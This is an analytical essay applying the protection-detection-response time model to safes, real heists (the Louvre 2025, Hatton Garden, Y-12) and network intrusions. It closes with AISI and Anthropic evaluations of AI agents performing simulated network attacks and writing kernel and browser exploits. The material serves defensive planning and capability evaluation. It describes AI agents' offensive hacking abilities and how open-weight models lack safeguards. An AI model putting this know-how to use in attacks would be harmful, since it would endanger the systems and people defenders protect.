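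Both schemes assume that the burglar wants to take something. A spy may instead want to copy a document without the owner finding out, and the US government rates its containers with this in mind. Blaze distinguishes three kinds of entry by the evidence they leave. Forced entry leaves obvious damage, covert entry leaves traces that an expert might find but a user wouldn't notice, and surreptitious entry leaves no trace.

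The General Services Administration, which supplies approved containers to federal agencies, gives a time for each kind in its buyers' guide, GSA (2026).

| Container | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5, for secrets and valuables | 10 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |
| Class 5-W, for weapons | 10 man-minutes | none listed | none listed |
| Class 6, for secrets | no requirement | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |

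NAVFAC EXWC, a US Navy engineering centre, gives the same times for Class 5 and Class 6 cabinets.

A Class 6 cabinet can hold top secret papers without any requirement to resist a crowbar, because forced entry is easy to detect. An owner who finds a wrecked drawer the next morning knows that the papers are no longer secret and can change the codes or the plans. Surreptitious entry leaves no trace, so D may have no limit. Blaze remarks that for confidential material, prompt discovery of a successful attack can matter almost as much as preventing it. The required time accordingly rises from 10 man-minutes for forced entry to 1,200 for surreptitious entry. For weapons, the guide lists only forced entry, since a missing rifle is evidence of the theft.

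These times also differ from UL's because they are measured in man-minutes. A man-minute is one person's work for one minute. Two people often can't share the work, because a lock has only one dial, but when they can, they finish a 30 man-minute job in 15 minutes. Man-minutes can therefore overstate the elapsed time, whereas UL's net minutes nearly always understate it.

Blaze notes that an intruder can also spread many attacks on a lock over several sessions, as long as nobody changes the combination in between. Twenty man-hours could be split into ten two-hour visits. If a guard interrupts one visit without noticing what the intruder was doing, the intruder loses only the rest of that visit. Changing the combination makes the intruder start over, like a reset in Farhang and Grossklags's game.

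### How few tests stand behind a time

A rating may be based on very few break-in attempts. EN 1143-1 requires at least one test for partial access and one for complete access to a free-standing safe, and more if some area of the safe seems weaker. The standard states that the results depend on the testing team's skill, and recommends noting in the report that they apply only to the sample tested.

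Guarded sites have the same problem on a larger scale. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) found in a Sandia study, *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, that budgets and schedules often limited tests of a barrier to six repetitions or fewer. Many tasks were tested only one to three times, and analysts sometimes filled the gaps with expert opinion or tests on smaller models.

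Analysts traditionally take one time from these data for each task on the intruder's path and add up the times. They may use the average, the minimum or some mixture. Some subtract 50% from the average to represent a highly capable adversary, or add 50% to represent a less capable one. Analysts may then multiply the result to allow for smoke, loud noise or gunfire, sometimes on their own judgement.

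Rivera and colleagues object that if every task is assigned its shortest plausible time, the total describes a team that is exceptionally lucky at every step. The error grows with the number of steps, so it depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Breaking through a wall with explosives can be counted as one task or six, including placing the charge, retreating and clearing the hole. The shortest plausible times for the six tasks may add up to much less than the shortest plausible time for the whole job. The site then pays for guards and barriers to stop an attack that is very unlikely to happen.

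Their alternative is Bayesian statistics, which revises an initial estimate as evidence arrives. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how long experts believe a task will take. Each time measured in a test then shifts and narrows the distribution. The analyst combines the distributions for all the tasks into one for the whole path and compares it with the response time. Different priors can represent intruders of different skill, and multipliers can allow for fatigue, poor light or heat.

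A small invented example shows how this works. Testers get through a barrier three times, in 4, 6 and 9 minutes, after an expert had guessed 10. The traditional average is 6.3 minutes, and subtracting 50% gives 3.2. For the Bayesian calculation, assume that the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 0.4, and give the expert's guess the same weight as one test. The middle estimate is then the geometric mean of all four figures:

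(10 × 4 × 6 × 9)^(1/4) ≈ 6.8 minutes

The calculation also gives a probability of about 12% that the next attempt will take less than 4 minutes, the shortest time in the three tests, so that time can't be treated as a lower limit. The probability that the attempt will take less than the cautious figure of 3.2 minutes is about 4%.

For five such barriers in a row, the traditional method adds up five cautious times and gets about 16 minutes. If the intruders' speed at one barrier is independent of their speed at the others, the Bayesian chance of getting through all five that fast is less than one in 10,000, which supports the complaint about compounding. But if a team that is fast at one barrier is equally fast at the others, the chance is about 4%, the same as for a single barrier. The case for a less cautious total therefore depends on whether the site expects intruders who would need luck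 at each barrier or a very skilled team, for whom the traditional total is fairly sensible.

Rivera and colleagues demonstrate both methods on the same facility. The traditional calculation gives one total based on average times and another based on averages less 50%. The statistical calculation gives a distribution of breach times and, from it, the probability that the response team intercepts the intruders. They conclude that their method can produce mathematically defensible distributions from small data sets. A distribution is more useful than a single total because it shows how often the barrier would fail early. But with two or three tests, much of its shape still comes from the prior.

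### Points for software

The nearest counterpart for software is a score called attack potential. It is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard that approved laboratories use to evaluate the security of computer products. An evaluator who finds a possible attack scores it on five factors and adds up the points. In version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation methodology, an attack might score as follows.

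| Factor | Range of points | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 19 for over six months | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 8 for several kinds of expert | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, 11 for critical secrets | Public information | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 10 for difficult access | Easy access | 1 |
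| Equipment | 0 for standard, 9 for several custom-built kinds | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | | 15 |

A total from 14 to 19 means the attack requires "moderate" attack potential. If the attack works, the product can be rated as resistant only to attackers in the bands below moderate. If the same work took a day, the total would fall to 11, in the next band down, "enhanced-basic".

The scheme resembles the European one for safes, which also gives points for skill and equipment, but the two differ mainly in what they time. A safe test times only the attack itself, starting when the tool touches the metal, after the testers have studied the blueprints. Elapsed time in the Common Criteria also includes finding the flaw and developing the attack. The three weeks in the example might consist of 20 days in the attacker's own office and ten seconds on the victim's machine. Only the ten seconds belong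 to P, and the score doesn't separate them from the rest. A defender therefore can't use attack potential as P in P > D + R, although an evaluator can use it to compare products.

### Why software got no general rating in minutes

This difference also explains much of why Tan's proposal failed as a general scheme. Someone who knows exactly where to drill a safe must still drill through the steel, which takes about as long the tenth time as the first. If software were tested on UL's terms, with the design known and the preparation complete, many programs would have a net working time of a few seconds once the testers had found a usable flaw, and no time to record if they had found none. This is Schneier's objection about the unit of measurement.

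Blaze observes that few weaknesses in physical security lead to the catastrophic failures common in computers, where a cheap, low-risk attack can bring a large, easily repeated benefit. A gang that learns to open one model of safe in 20 minutes still needs 20 minutes for each safe and risks arrest each time, whereas someone who has written a working attack on a program can run it against thousands of copies.

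A rating for software would also go out of date quickly, as Schneier warned. Blaze wrote in 2004 that information security had no metrics close to those of physical security, which can be combined to calculate, for example, how quickly someone must respond to an alarm.

Safes now partly test the idea, because many of their locks contain software. Blaze thought it "not at all clear" how to even measure the security of such locks. GSA's 2026 guide nevertheless lists an electromechanical lock and an electronic one for its Class 5 and Class 6 containers, and gives the same 20 man-hours with either lock. A time rating can evidently cover a small device with one function, a fixed design and a buyer who controls which models agencies may use. A general-purpose computer that runs changing software for many users meets none of those conditions.

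## How alarms and responses have performed against human intruders

A safe's rating covers only P. The other two terms, detection and response time, depend largely on people, who have to believe an alarm and then send help to the right place. Four well-documented intrusions into guarded places show how this can go wrong. There are many more cases from computer networks, but their timing is much less well recorded.

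### The Louvre, October 2025

On 19 October 2025, thieves raised a goods lift against the river side of the Louvre, forced a window of the Apollo Gallery and left with eight pieces of jewellery worth €88 million by one estimate. Most of the times below come from two parliamentary hearings on 5 February 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026) records the testimony of Patrice Faure, the Paris police prefect. Its *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the testimony of the inspectors, led by Noël Corbin, who investigated the theft for the culture ministry.

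| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30 | The lift parks on the pavement |
| 9:34 | The thieves force the window, and its alarm sounds within two seconds |
| 9:35:33 | The museum's control room telephones the local police station |
| 9:36 | A passing cyclist reports something odd |
| 9:37 | Police send the four nearest crews |
| About 9:38 | The control room first looks at the outside camera, and the thieves leave |
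| 9:39 | The first police car arrives |

The thieves' departure time is inferred from The Irish Times' *Louvre jewellery heist inquiry exposes ignored warnings over unsecured window* (2026), which reports that the whole theft took less than eight minutes. The prefect and the inspectors differ by a minute on when the museum's emergency alarm reached the police.

P was about eight minutes, counted from the arrival of the lift. The alarm came four minutes in and the first police car arrived five minutes later, so D + R was about nine minutes. Most of these times are accurate only to the minute, which is too imprecise to calculate the exact margin, but the inspectors put it at 30 seconds. "Give or take 30 seconds, guards or police could have intercepted them," Corbin said, according to Associated Press' *Louvre thieves escaped with just 30 seconds to spare, Senate inquiry finds* (2025).

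Faure told the deputies that his officers had arrived in under three minutes. That fairly describes the police's part of the response, but R starts with the alarm, so it also includes the first minute and a half, which the museum took.

The inspectors named three possible sources of the missing half-minute. The first was the camera. Only one of the two cameras near the window was working, and it clearly recorded the preparations, including the lift going up. The control room had too few screens to show every picture, so nobody looked until 9:38. If somebody had understood the picture at 9:31, seven minutes would have remained for a response that took five. But a guard might well have taken the thieves for builders, since, as Faure pointed out, a van parked against a façade is an everyday sight in Paris.

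The second was the window, whose glass held for about three seconds, compared with about two minutes for the display cases inside. A 2018 security audit by the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels had recommended equally strong glass for the window and the cases, along with a camera and infrared beams on the balcony. The museum replaced the cases but did not strengthen the window to match, partly because different departments looked after the building and the exhibition rooms. It had also removed an outer grille in 2003, and later decided not to put it back because it believed firefighters needed the window for access, though it had not asked them.

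The third was the location of the break-in. A staff member radioed that there was a violent intrusion in the Apollo Gallery, but the gallery is long and a blind hid the broken window, so the control room couldn't tell how the thieves had got in. Private guards outside waited more than two minutes to learn that the thieves had entered from the quay. The inspectors say the police first headed for the glass pyramid at the main entrance and passed the escaping thieves. Faure doubted any minutes had been lost, and said some crews had gone to the perimeter while others looked for museum staff who knew what was happening.

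The window alarm worked almost perfectly, but it sounded after the critical detection point, when about four minutes of the theft were left and the response needed five. The Ministère de la Culture's *Enquête administrative confiée à l'IGAC* also found that the alarms had functioned and that the staff had followed their procedures. Those procedures reflected ten years in which French museums had prepared mainly for terrorist attacks, so the staff concentrated on getting visitors out. In 2024 only 3% of the Louvre's reception and surveillance staff had training in theft and intrusion. The museum scored intrusion at 8 out of 64 in its risk register, down from 12 a year earlier.

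The thieves also used disc cutters on glass that, according to the inspectors, had been tested only with guns and sledgehammers. Alexis Corbière, the deputy who was the inquiry's rapporteur, had heard the defence that battery-powered cutters did not exist when Van Cleef & Arpels wrote its audit. The cases still held for two minutes, and the thieves made only a small opening, so a new tool can shorten P without reducing it to zero. The jewellers of the nearby Place Vendôme replace their display cases every five years to keep up with new tools.

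A response that comes too late to stop a theft can still help catch the thieves. In the Louvre robbery, guards reached the quay in time to stop the robbers from destroying the evidence they left behind, and DNA on that evidence led investigators to the robbers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Louvre Robbers Escaped With Less Than a Minute to Spare* reports that police arrested all four suspects but were still looking for the jewels.

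Faure concluded that a response plan is useful only after the people in it have rehearsed it together several times, which they had not done. Many museums have no such plan. *Rapport sur la protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées* (Portier and Corbière, 2026) cites a survey for 2024 in which 54% of the 616 French museums that answered questions about security had video surveillance and 23% had an emergency and risk-prevention plan.

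### Hatton Garden, Y-12 and Geneva

The vault of the Hatton Garden Safe Deposit company in London took burglars far longer to breach than the Louvre's window. They entered the building at about 9:20 p.m. on Thursday 2 April 2015, at the start of the Easter weekend. They interfered with the alarm, but it still sent a signal, and at 12:21 a.m. the monitoring company telephoned the Metropolitan Police. The police later admitted that their staff had graded the call as requiring no response, contrary to procedure. A security guard came about an hour after the alarm, saw nothing wrong from outside and left.

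The burglars, still at work below, spent the night breaking through the vault's concrete wall, found a heavy cabinet blocking the hole, and gave up at about eight in the morning. They returned on Saturday night and left early on Sunday with the contents of dozens of boxes. Staff discovered the burglary on Tuesday morning.

The burglars finally left about 57 hours after they first entered, and the alarm reached the police three hours after entry. The police were minutes away by car and had some 54 hours to arrive. Sending a car would have mattered more than any plausible improvement to the wall. But an officer who checked only the front door might have left, as the guard did, so the response also needed someone with a key and a reason to go downstairs.

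At the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium, the sensors worked but the staff discounted their alarms. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through a series of fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium store. They took roughly two hours to walk in, and spent most of that time crossing a wooded ridge before they reached the fences with sensors. At the wall, they painted slogans, hung banners and hammered on it, then waited for the guards.

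The Department of Energy's inspector general reported a month later that the guards were used to frequent false alarms and a camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. When the first officer drove up, the three intruders wanted to surrender.

Guards can come to ignore a sensor when almost all of its alarms are false. Suppose that wind and animals set off a fence sensor 20 times a day, and that a real intruder comes once in ten years. The guards then hear 73,000 false alarms for each true one. A guard who ignores them all is almost never wrong, but the sensor no longer protects the site. The sensor might detect 99% of intruders, but detection time (D) runs until the defender *knows* of the attack. At Y-12, that took until an officer saw the activists. Protection time (P) had already run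 out by then, because their goal was to reach the wall and mark it. Thieves after the uranium would still have had to get through the building's very thick walls.

Farhang and Grossklags open their paper with the fourth case. On 17 February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the aircraft and was taking it to Geneva. He landed there at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, at lunchtime or at weekends.

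Farhang and Grossklags count the time to take over the plane and fly it to its destination as P, which makes P several hours. The hijacker cut D short by announcing himself. Reaction was the failure, since the Swiss fighters came on duty an hour and 58 minutes after the landing. It is less clear what they could have done earlier. Italian and French fighters did accompany the airliner, and it still reached Geneva, because an escort can watch a hijacked plane or shoot it down but cannot take back the controls. Nobody was hurt, and the co-pilot, who wanted asylum, gave himself up. (Switzerland has since put fighters on call around the clock.)

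| Case | Time the intruder still needed at the alarm | Response | Term that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre, 2025 | About 4 minutes | Police car after about 5 minutes | D and R, narrowly, with a weak window |
| Hatton Garden, 2015 | About 54 hours | No police, and a guard who left again | R |
| Y-12, 2012 | Minutes | One officer, after the activists had reached the wall | D, because staff discounted the alarms |
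| Geneva, 2014 | The rest of a flight to Geneva | No Swiss fighters until two hours after landing | R |

The response failed outright at Hatton Garden and Geneva, so a short protection time (P) was not the problem in either place. At the Louvre, the response came slightly too late. Even at Y-12, the equipment detected the intruders before the staff did.

### Dwell time and breakout time

Network security has two standard measures, dwell time and breakout time. Dwell time is the time from an intrusion to its discovery, and it is the closest measure of D in records of real intrusions. Breakout time, as IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* explains, is the time from an intruder's first access to a system until the intruder moves to other machines on the same network. It is only part of P, because the files or accounts the intruder wants are usually beyond the first machine.

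The newest annual figures come from two security companies. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout times for financially motivated intrusions in the same year.

| Measure | 2025 | Earlier | Extreme in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | Median 14 days | 11 days in 2024 | Average of 393 days in cases involving one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM |
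| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Average 29 minutes | About 48 minutes in 2024 | Fastest 27 seconds |
| Hand-off from one criminal group to another (Mandiant) | Median 22 seconds | More than 8 hours in 2022 | None given |

The 48-minute figure follows from Salivio's report in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) that breakout was 65% faster than the year before. She adds that in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access.

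Fourteen days is nearly 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The comparison is rough because it sets one firm's median against another firm's average, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large. Schwartau's imaginary company, with its exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds, would respond well before the average breakout. It would be too slow to stop the intruder who started copying data after four minutes, and the one who broke out in 27 seconds would have done so before anybody had read the alert.

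These figures come from the companies' own cases, not a random sample of intrusions. Mandiant's median can change with the mix of victims who ask for help, even if defenders get no faster or slower. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The median for each of those groups was 122 days.

Dwell time is also a doubtful measure of how well defenders detect intrusions. In 14% of Mandiant's investigations, and 44% of those involving ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Dwell time is then counted only up to the ransom demand, which usually comes after the attacker has finished. Gangs that work faster therefore shorten dwell time even if defenders get no better at detection. Only 52% of organisations found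 the first evidence themselves, and the rest heard from outsiders.

Evidence about P is also lost when intruders go undetected for a long time. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so if they discover an intruder after 393 days, they can't reconstruct how the intruder got in or how long it took. Some intruders also clear the logs, much as a burglar might disable an alarm. Even a fast response to a published flaw may be too slow. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average were using the flaw a week before a patch existed.

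The intruders in this record are still mostly human. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI than a year earlier, but Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. It traces the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and organisational failures.

### Looking for P, D and R in incident data

Before building their game, Farhang and Grossklags tried to estimate Schwartau's three terms from the VERIS Community Database, a collection of 5,856 publicly disclosed incidents up to 2016. They kept the 1,795 that involved hacking or malicious software. Only 473 of these had any timing information beyond the date of the incident.

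| Term | What the database records | Entries with a usable number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Time until data left the victim | 5 | 2 days to 2 months |
| D | Time until discovery | 150 | Average 198 days, from 10 hours to 6 years |
| R | Time until containment | 58 | Average 10.5 days |

Five of the 1,795 cases record P, the time until the data was taken. Four of those also record D, the time until discovery, and in all four the data was taken before discovery. The gap was smallest in a case where P was seven days and D was ten, and largest in one where P was two months and D was a year. Farhang and Grossklags offer this only as a very preliminary sign that P is shorter than D.

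The figures for reaction time (R) are hard to interpret. The database defines containment time as starting at the first compromise, so it should be at least as long as discovery time. In many entries it is shorter, probably because the people who filled in the form started counting at discovery. Containment times counted that way would measure R, but nobody can tell which entries they are.

The average of 198 days is probably too high, because Farhang and Grossklags had to leave out every entry that gave a unit without a number, and that removed the quickest discoveries. Their table of incidents with a containment time has 34 rows, and 15 of them give the discovery time only as "seconds", "minutes" or "hours". Leaving these out explains why the shortest discovery time in the sample is ten hours.

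The same 15 incidents are the paper's best evidence about reaction. The victims knew of the attack almost at once, but took between an hour and two months to contain it. Some of these attacks may have been obvious without any detection effort, such as one that knocks a website offline, but containment still usually took hours or days.

Detection is thus the weakest term in most of the network record, and reaction becomes the weakest once detection is quick. For buildings the pattern is closer to the reverse, at least in these four cases. Concrete and steel take time to get through, and a door alarm usually sounds within seconds, so P can exceed D + R by hours if somebody responds. Schwartau's complaint that network security neglected reaction fits Hatton Garden better than it fits the average company in the database.

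### The attacks that nobody records

This evidence does not give the rate at which defences fail, because its sources favour incidents that went badly. Parliament does not hold hearings about a thief who was deterred by the grille on a museum's window. A burglar caught outside the building may appear in a local court record, but without a timeline to the second. Companies call in Mandiant after a breach, and have little reason to call when their own software removes an intruder within a minute. The VERIS database depends on public disclosure, which also favours incidents that went badly.

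The four physical cases above are famous because the defence failed or looked absurd, so "two out of four" is not evidence of how often responses fail in general. If a defence stops 95 of every 100 intruders and only the other five lead to an inquiry, the five reports will all describe a response that was too slow or a barrier that was too weak. A defence that faced five intruders and stopped none would produce the same five reports.

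A second gap biases the records in the opposite direction. Intrusions that nobody ever discovers don't enter any database, so the longest values of D are missing. This matters less for museums, where an empty case is visible, than for networks. Incident records therefore omit both quick defensive successes and permanent failures, and nobody knows how many of each there are. Measuring the probability of interruption requires counting every attempt, which in practice means staging the attacks.

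## Tests of AI agents against tasks timed on human experts

Researchers who test AI agents stage the attacks and count every attempt. They usually rate a task by the hours a skilled human needs for it, much as a safe is rated in minutes. But the human time is not a measure of how long the task will delay an agent. A TL-30 safe held off its testers for 30 minutes, whereas an agent may finish a 20-hour task in far less than 20 hours or never finish it.

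Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- Human working time is how long an expert needs for the task.
- The agent's clock time is how long the agent takes when it succeeds.
- The chance of success is the share of the agent's attempts that reach the goal.

When the attacker is an AI agent, P in P > D + R must be measured as the agent's own elapsed time. Most published results report other measures instead.

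### From expert hours to a time horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a suite of hacking tasks. In each task, the model must find and use a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how AISI converts the results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The model then attempts the tasks, and AISI uses its success rates to work out how long a task can be before the model's chance of success drops below 80%.

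By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 should succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that they resemble the tasks in the suite. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A defender cannot work out from these figures how many minutes Sonnet 4.5 itself needs.

A simple curve shows how the chance of success depends on length:

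p = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

Here h is the time the task takes a human, H is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An invented agent with H = 1 hour and b = 1 would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 4.8% of 20-hour tasks. With 20 independent attempts at a 20-hour task, it would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. A 20-hour barrier therefore may not hold against an agent with a one-hour horizon.

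| | Burglary rating | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reference attacker | Trained testers with a listed set of tools | Human security experts |
| What the time covers | Net working time, after the testers have studied the design | The expert's whole effort, including finding the way in |
| What the result describes | The barrier | The attacker |
| Form of the result | The safe held for the stated time | The agent succeeds at a stated rate |

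Both methods depend on a reference attacker, so they can mislead when the real attacker works differently. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. Two tasks that take people the same time can therefore be very different barriers to the same agent.

### A network attack rated at 20 hours

AISI built a longer test, The Last Ones, which imitates an attack on a company's network. The agent starts inside the network with no passwords and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes a standard agent that uses ordinary security-testing tools in a virtual environment. The network has about 20 machines in four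 sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the test.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published that month, reports a success rate of 3 in 10. Digital Today gives 2 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's May post raised GPT-5.5's rate to 3 in 10 and added results for a later version of Mythos Preview.

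| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | None given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | None given |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is still probably real, because the newer one also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that network before. A defender who tests a barrier against a model may therefore need to test again when the developer updates the model, even if its name stays the same.

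A small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the chance of finishing a 32-step attack. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, an agent would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish three in ten attempts and 98.4% to finish six in ten. The steps are evidently not equally hard, though. An agent with 96.3% reliability at every step would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, so its failures probably clustered late in the attack.

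Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, forty times the cap in the time-horizon tests. Mythos Preview kept getting further as it used more tokens, up to the limit, and AISI expects that it would get further still with a larger budget. AISI calculates that a run of this size cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more tokens on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Unlike Schwartau's rule, which compares times, Breunig's compares token budgets and leaves out detection, so it suits a network that nobody is watching, like the one AISI tested.

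The simulated company has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. (Digital Today describes the test as simulating defences, but this conflicts with AISI's account.) The only limit on the agent is its token budget. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to, but draws no conclusion about whether it could attack well-defended ones.

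Defenders could make a large difference even to an agent of the same skill. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its attempts and can try again after each failure. If nobody is watching, it succeeds eventually. If half of its failures alert a defender who then shuts it out permanently, its overall chance of success falls to

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

and if nine failures in ten do so, to 0.32. The sum assumes that the defender never interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded, so a quick response would lower both figures.

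The benchmark *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) puts defences on the machines under attack. The agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past these defences, but they left warning signals when under pressure. Their results varied widely between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

AISI has since tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. A full-length run cost an estimated $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all its tests, AISI found that the two open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If only the best closed models can pass a barrier, attackers may therefore be able to use a similar, unmonitored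 model within months.

### How long the agents themselves take

AISI reports progress through The Last Ones in tokens. A token count doesn't convert neatly into time, because the time taken also depends on how fast the model runs and how long it waits for its tools.

GPT-5.5 solved an exercise in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. According to Digital Today, AISI estimated that a human expert might take about 12 hours. That would make the model about 70 times as fast as the expert.

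At that ratio, the 20-hour network attack would take 17 minutes. One striking success on a different kind of task is poor evidence for the ratio, so 17 minutes only illustrates what P might be. Some defenders wouldn't need the exact figure. Schwartau's imaginary company, with its exposure time of 9 minutes and 10 seconds, would stop the attack whether it took 17 minutes or 20 hours, while a company that took Mandiant's median of 14 days to notice an intrusion would be too late in either case.

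Anthropic has published times for a different kind of work, writing exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into a usable attack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, without human help. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Carlini and colleagues describe two of them:

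| Exploit | Human working time | Agent's clock time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kernel exploit | Days to weeks, historically | Half a day | Under $1,000 |
| Second, harder kernel exploit | Days to weeks, historically | Under a day | Under $2,000 |

The human figure is a general statement about skilled researchers, and nobody was timed on these two flaws. Carlini and colleagues also chose the two exploits because they best showed what the model could do. They work for Anthropic and acknowledge that some of their claims are hard to verify, because they can't publish details of unfixed flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses the sceptics' case, including the argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks yet caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it. That argument casts doubt on how exceptional Mythos Preview is, but if anything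 it implies that more than one model has these abilities.

The model spent the half day preparing an attack, not carrying one out, so although this is a real clock time, it isn't P. It matters more for how quickly companies need to install fixes. Suppose a program's developers publish a fix along with enough information to locate the flaw, and a company installs the fix a week later. If an attacker needs ten days to write an exploit, the company is protected three days before the exploit is ready, but if a model writes one in half a day, the company is exposed for six and a half days. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise companies to install security updates faster.

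Their search for unknown flaws also shows that one agent's time can differ from the total effort. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. With enough computers, somebody could do many of those runs at once, so the search might take little longer than a single run. GSA's man-minutes also don't show how long an attack would take if the work were done in parallel.

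### Friction and hard barriers

Some defences rely on friction, which makes an attack tedious. Carlini and colleagues think that such defences "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", because large numbers of agents can get through tedious steps quickly. They still regard hard barriers, which aim to make an attack impossible, as important. They base this judgement on their experience with the model rather than on an experiment comparing the two kinds of defence.

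The results reported by Carlini and colleagues offer some support for distinguishing hard barriers from those that only slow an attacker. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but the kernel's layers of defence prevented it from exploiting any of them remotely. The distinction is less firm than it sounds, however. One of the two examples of a hard barrier that Carlini and colleagues give is a technique that randomises the kernel's location in memory, but they also report exploits in which the model used an additional flaw to get past it, so the technique is a hard barrier only against an attacker who lacks such a flaw.

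A rating in human hours can't tell friction from difficulty. Imagine a barrier that takes an expert 20 hours because there are 2,000 settings to check, at 36 seconds each. An agent that checks one setting a second finishes in 33 minutes, and twenty copies of the agent finish in under two. Blaze's automatic dialling machine removed the same kind of friction from combination locks. Another barrier might take the same expert 20 hours because the expert needs an idea that is hard to come by. Extra copies may help there too, but nobody can work out by how much from the 20 hours. (Some delays, such as a waiting period that a separate system enforces, don't depend on the attacker's skill.)

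The time saved can also change abruptly from one model to the next, and a barrier that nearly always held can start to fail often. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so it doesn't measure the success rate against a real user's browser.

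### What a 20-hour barrier needs a year later

If agents manage longer tasks each year, a barrier with a fixed human time gives less protection each year. Let h₀ be its human working time today and T the number of months in which the agents' time horizon doubles. To keep the same ratio to the horizon after t months, the barrier needs a human time of

h = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

If h₀ is 20 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, so the barrier must grow to 160 hours to keep the chance of success at 4.8%. This follows because the chance of success on the invented agent's curve depends only on h/H. If the barrier stayed at 20 hours, the agent would have an eight-hour horizon and a 29% chance of success after a year.

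The answer is sensitive to the doubling time. AISI estimated it at eight months in November 2025 and revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, for tasks since late 2024. It also calculated a doubling time from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering.

| Doubling time | Basis | Human time needed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 57 hours |
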